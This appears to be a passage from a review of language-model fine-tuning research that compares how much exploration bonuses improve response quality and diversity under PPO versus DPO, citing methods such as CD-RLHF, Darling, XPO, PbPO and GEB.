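Exploration incentives improve quality about as little in PPO as in DPO. Plain PPO achieves about 95% of CD-RLHF's average gain in reward, and GRPO without normalisation achieves 89% of Darling's gain on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model. For XPO, which builds on DPO, the share was 90%. PbPO is the exception. Online PPO achieves only 16% of its gain on LLaMA2-7B and 45% on Qwen2-7B, but the two methods differ in more than exploration.

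The evidence that exploration bonuses improve quality is less reliable for PPO than for DPO. Li and colleagues repeated their GEB runs, but the CD-RLHF and Darling results don't include similar repeats. These two groups also each reran an older diversity method, and both methods did poorly on quality. When Sun and colleagues reran a method that rewards differences between sentences, the reward fell by 0.03 on average. In the other rerun, rewarding unlikely responses lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores on both models. Both methods came from other tasks, red-teaming and theorem proving.

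The evidence that exploration incentives increase diversity is stronger for PPO than for DPO. GEB changed the share of distinct four-word sequences by at most 0.3 points, while Darling more than doubled the number of distinct responses on the 8B model. This is partly because CD-RLHF and Darling reward novelty or variety directly.
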